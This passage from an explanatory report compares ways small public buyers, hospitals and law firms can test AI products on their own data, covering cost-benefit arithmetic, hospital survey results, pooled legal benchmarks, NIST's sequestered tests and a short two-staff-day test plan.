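Suppose a vendor charges 50 cents a letter. A $20,000 contract covers 40,000 letters over four years, and a $2 million contract covers 4 million. Suppose also that each misfiled letter costs $10 in staff time, that the test has a one-in-four chance of changing which vendor the buyer chooses, and that when it does, the new vendor is on average 3 percentage points more accurate.

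| | $20,000 contract | $2 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| Errors avoided if the choice changes | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Gain if the choice changes | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
| Expected gain from testing | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the full test | $15,160 | $15,160 |

The full test would cost more than it gained for the small contract, even if it were certain to change the choice. For the large contract, it would be worth running with just a 1.3 percent chance of changing the choice. The cost and the gain are equal at a contract of about $100,000.

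Many public contracts are worth well over that. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) reports a median value of about $1 million for more than 600 state AI contracts. Those contracts cover many kinds of system, and a county's contracts are probably smaller.

Serious errors can make the full test worth its cost for a small buyer. About 800 of the 40,000 letters would be reports of a death. If the better product misfiled 5 percent of them instead of 20 percent, it would avoid 120 errors. The test would pay for itself if each error did more than about $400 of harm, counting the harm to families as well as the office's own costs. The gain is also larger if the test shows that no product is better than the clerks, because the county then saves the whole price of the contract.

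### Which hospitals test

Hospitals provide the best figures on who tests AI locally. A *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65 percent used predictive models, such as those that warn of sepsis. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

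*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) adds a second year of data. The table shows what share of hospitals using predictive AI had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models on local data.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
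| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% |

Local testing became more common overall, but not among independent hospitals. In 2024, belonging to a hospital system made a much larger difference to whether a hospital tested than its number of beds did. This fits the idea that small organisations test when they can share the work.

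The survey's wording may explain part of the gap. The question covered models evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if a larger one in its group had run the check. The answers are also self-reported, only about half of the invited hospitals replied, and a yes could refer to a test done before or after purchase.

Hospitals have since adopted generative AI much faster than seems prudent given these figures. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, among hospitals that did not consistently check their predictive models for accuracy or bias or monitor them in use, 28 percent were already using generative AI in 2024. A year later, 77 percent of all hospitals were using it and 73 percent had AI note-taking, according to *Generative AI adoption is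 more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

### One hospital group's effort

McLeod Health's test of four AI note-taking products shows what a buyer without a research department can manage. The group has seven hospitals and more than 1,200 clinicians. Its staff and a billing expert based the 15 scripts on the five most common kinds of visit in each of three specialties (family medicine, cardiology and general surgery). The sessions took several hours over two days, and all 25 raters returned their rankings within two weeks. Frost and colleagues report that the whole selection, including the later demonstrations, took place between March and June 2024.

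McLeod used invented patients, so it had no real records to anonymise, and its main expense was people's time. If the sessions lasted eight hours in all and each rater spent another three hours reading notes, the raters alone put in 275 hours, more than the county's whole test took. Six raters would have needed 66 hours and still given McLeod several opinions on every note.

McLeod's leaders had expected a well-established vendor to suit them best, but in the test a lesser-known one did better than a prominent competitor. The size of the gain is harder to judge. Frost and colleagues estimate that the product McLeod chose brought in an extra $2,629 per clinician per month, mostly from additional visits, but they had no comparison group and can't rule out seasonal effects. Their estimate also compares having the product with having none, while the break-even rule requires the difference between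 the two finalists. McLeod cancelled the side-by-side trial that could have measured that difference.

### Ways to share

Ten counties that split the $15,160 bill would pay about $1,500 each. For a $20,000 contract with an expected gain of $3,000, the full test is then worthwhile unless coordinating ten counties doubles each county's cost. But sharing also changes who controls the test and how closely it matches each buyer's work.

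| Arrangement | Who holds the items | Secrecy lost | Relevance lost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing group's common set | The group or a lead member | More staff see the items, and vendors' services receive them | Members' forms and rules differ | Members, in money and staff time |
| Questions pooled by law firms | A testing company | Contributors know their own items, and vendors' services receive all of them | The questions reflect the firms that contribute | Firms, in lawyers' time, and the testing company |
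| Data that stays with each buyer | Each buyer | Little, if the product runs on the buyer's machines | Little | Each buyer, for its own items |
| Commercial private benchmark | The company that sells or publishes it | Depends on whose machines run the test | Often a great deal | The company, whose clients may include developers |
| NIST's sequestered tests | NIST | Little, because NIST runs the models | Little for the owner of the data, possibly a lot for others | Taxpayers, and the owner of the data |

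#### A purchasing group

US public buyers already share tenders. Under a cooperative agreement, one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract, and other states and local governments can use that contract without running their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. A shared test carries a similar risk, because one badly drawn sample would mislead every buyer that relied on it.

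Ten counties could each contribute 50 letters to a common test set, and a lead county could run it during a single tender. The scores would measure how well each product handles the group's mail on average. The winning product may do worse than its average in a county that receives most of its letters in Spanish or whose state has different appeal rules. Each county should therefore see the results on its own 50 letters, although a sample that small can reveal only a large problem.

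Counties can share test results more easily than private firms can. Guha and colleagues point out that law firms compete for the same clients, so a firm that finds a better product has a reason to keep the results to itself. County benefits offices don't compete with each other, so they lose nothing by comparing scores.

#### Law firms' pooled questions

Some law firms have pooled questions and answers for testing AI products. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, collected 200 questions and reference answers for its legal research test from firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss. It gave no vendor a copy in advance. In July 2025 it sent the questions one at a time, nearly always through the vendors' APIs, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from.

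The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69. A four-point spread on 200 questions is too small to settle which product is best. Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, a difference that would matter to some firms but isn't visible in the average.

A larger problem is that some products are missing from the results, because Vals lets vendors withdraw them before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one big vendor took part and then kept its results private. LexisNexis had withdrawn from Vals's first legal study, saying that a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That is a fair complaint about a report that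 appears three months after the test, but a law firm whose lawyers mostly use the missing products learns nothing about them.

Withdrawal can also inflate the scores that remain. Suppose Vals tested eight equally good products and chance moved each score by about 3 points. If every vendor with a below-average score withdrew, the remaining products would look, on average, more than 2 points better than they were. A purchasing group can avoid this by requiring bidders to agree that their scores will be published to its members.

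In the study, vendors had already cut off Vals's access by the time it found a mistake in one question, so it could not run a corrected version and had to drop the question. To avoid this, the county should keep its test accounts open until it has settled any disputes.

Small firms can take part in shared testing, and LawSites' *Vals AI issues open call for vendors to participate* (2025) reports that Vals also invited solo practitioners and in-house lawyers. Guha and colleagues worry that the largest members of a buyers' group will steer the test towards their own work, or that rich and poor buyers will form separate groups with tests of very different quality. In the first case, a solo lawyer who handles evictions may find little of use in questions from firms that advise investment funds.

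#### Data that stays at home

Hospitals can share a test without sharing patients' records. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, sends the model to each hospital. The hospital runs it on its own patients' data and returns only the scores. The vendor has to package its model and let the hospitals run it, and the hospitals have to label their data the same way.

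Counties could apply the idea using only a spreadsheet. Suppose ten counties use the same categories and scoring guide, test the same product on 100 of their own letters each, and share only the number of correct answers. A score near 85 percent would be accurate to within about 7 points for one county, but to within about 2 points for the group. The counties would not share claimants' letters with each other, although the vendor's service would still receive them all unless the counties ran the product themselves.

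Sharing the testing works only if every county follows the same rules. If one county counts a letter with two requests as correct when the product finds only one of them, and the others require both, its score will be higher even though the product did no better. The counties could check for such differences by each labeling the same 20 invented letters before the test.

#### Commercial private benchmarks

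A small buyer can also rely on a private benchmark that a company has already built and run. This costs the buyer little or nothing, but the company may earn money from AI vendors. Vals discloses that at least one of the vendors in its legal research study was a customer. Scale AI, which holds the private code in SWE-bench Pro, sells data and services to AI developers.

None of this shows that either company favoured a client. But the sums involved give both companies a reason to avoid offending a client, perhaps by choosing tasks that suit it or letting it withdraw a bad result. Guha and colleagues see the same problem across legal AI, where organisations with enough money and access to run thorough tests tend to have conflicts of interest, while independent ones often can't afford to run them.

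Buyers can reduce the risk by asking which vendors pay the company and whether every vendor had the same number of attempts. They should also ask for a few sample items, because if the samples look nothing like the buyer's work, even a fairly obtained score will be of little use.

### NIST's sequestered tests

A government laboratory can run secret tests without selling anything to the vendors. Since 2000, NIST has tested face-recognition software on photographs it does not release, and published the results under the developers' names. Guha and colleagues treat this programme as the model for government testing when money and expertise are plentiful.

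Face recognition is unusually well suited to shared testing. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, a computer can mark millions of comparisons, and many agencies want the same task done. Sorting benefits letters also has definite answers that a computer can mark, but each office has its own categories, so the task differs from office to office.

NIST's newer programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), extends the idea to many tasks. An organisation supplies a data set and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data. The owner of the data gets measurements of leading models without having to run them itself. NIST published a four-phase plan for the programme in July 2026. In the first phase, now under way, it accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It plans to add a small number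 in the second phase, mainly to widen the range of tasks, and a large number in the third, then keep expanding in the fourth as needs change. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically, but it has set no dates for the later phases.

The programme began with three tests, all involving images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their sizes, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one openly available model from autumn 2025, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

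| Test | Task | Items | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether a chart shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Judge whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

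Random guessing would score 0.50 on the genome test, so the model did slightly worse than guessing. The test had 10,000 items, so chance can't explain the difference. This result would have been valuable to a laboratory that had planned to buy the model for that job. But in August 2026 the public results covered no other model, so they could not help anyone choose between products.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page says that some generalisation from these results may become possible once there are many more tests. Until then, the warning against generalising matters a lot to a neighbouring organisation that finds the score on the public leaderboard. It matters less to the organisation that supplied the data, since the score describes its own task.

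The county could not easily use AITE for its purchase. NIST chooses data sets partly by how easy they are to add and how much good they would do. It tests models in the order they arrive, which may not fit a tender's timetable. Vendors don't have to take part, and those that do would have to submit something that works with NIST's system, so they might submit only the model without the rest of the letter-sorting product.

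A county would need to ask NIST directly about privacy before sending it any letters. According to the programme's questions and answers, NIST will protect submitted data as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive government material. But the plan lists security strong enough for operational data of that kind as a goal for the finished programme. A group of counties with carefully anonymised letters would be a better candidate than one county with a contract to sign.

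### When a shared set becomes a target

The more buyers rely on a test, the more reason vendors have to tune their products to it. No vendor would spend much to raise a score that decides one $20,000 contract. If 100 counties used the same set, $2 million of business would depend on the results, and a vendor could afford an engineer to study the kinds of letters it contains. Vendors can also advertise a good result. Alexi, one of the four vendors in the Vals study, cited the study when it announced a new library of workflows.

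Repeated use also makes it easier for vendors to tune their services to the test set, because those services receive the letters in each tender. After several tenders, the set may be little more secret than a public benchmark, while buyers still trust it as a private one. Buyers could then be worse off than if they had used a public score and discounted it.

A purchasing group can limit the problem by replacing its letters every year. If ten counties each add 50 new letters at $7 a letter, each county pays about $350. The group can keep most of the plan, the scoring guide and the test agreement, so building a new set is expensive mainly for a single buyer.

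Members should also keep some letters out of the pool so that the group can compare each product's scores on shared and local letters, with an unchanged free model as the control. Even when the shared set is well run, fresh local letters show each county whether its mail is unusual.

### What two staff-days can buy

A small office can run a useful test in 16 hours. It should first ask other buyers for their results and cut the shortlist to two products. Then it can divide the time roughly like this:

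| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write down the decision, the categories and the result that would rule a product out | 1 |
| Draw 50 random letters and 10 reports of a death, and replace personal details | 6 |
| Have two clerks label every letter separately and settle disagreements | 4 |
| Run both products with the same settings and limits | 3 |
| Compare the answers and read every mistake | 2 |

At $40 an hour, this costs $640. The office should use a business account whose terms forbid training on its data, and it may need a lawyer to review those terms.

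Suppose the product, advertised at 94 percent accuracy, sorts 42 of the 50 random letters correctly, or 84 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 71 to 92 percent. The office can reasonably conclude that the advertised figure doesn't hold for its mail and ask the vendor why, but it can't tell whether the product's accuracy is closer to 75 percent or 90 percent.

With 50 letters, the office would reliably detect a difference between the two products only if they were about 15 points apart. If one gets 42 right and the other 44, the office should choose based on price, ease of use or a larger group's results. The 10 reports of a death can expose a product that often misfiles them, but even a perfect result is consistent with an error rate as high as 26 percent, so clerks would still have to check letters that might report a death.

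The small test can be worth its cost even for the $20,000 contract. Under the earlier assumptions, avoiding a product that is 15 points worse would save about $60,000 over four years, so the test saves money on average if it has more than about a one-in-90 chance of preventing that mistake.
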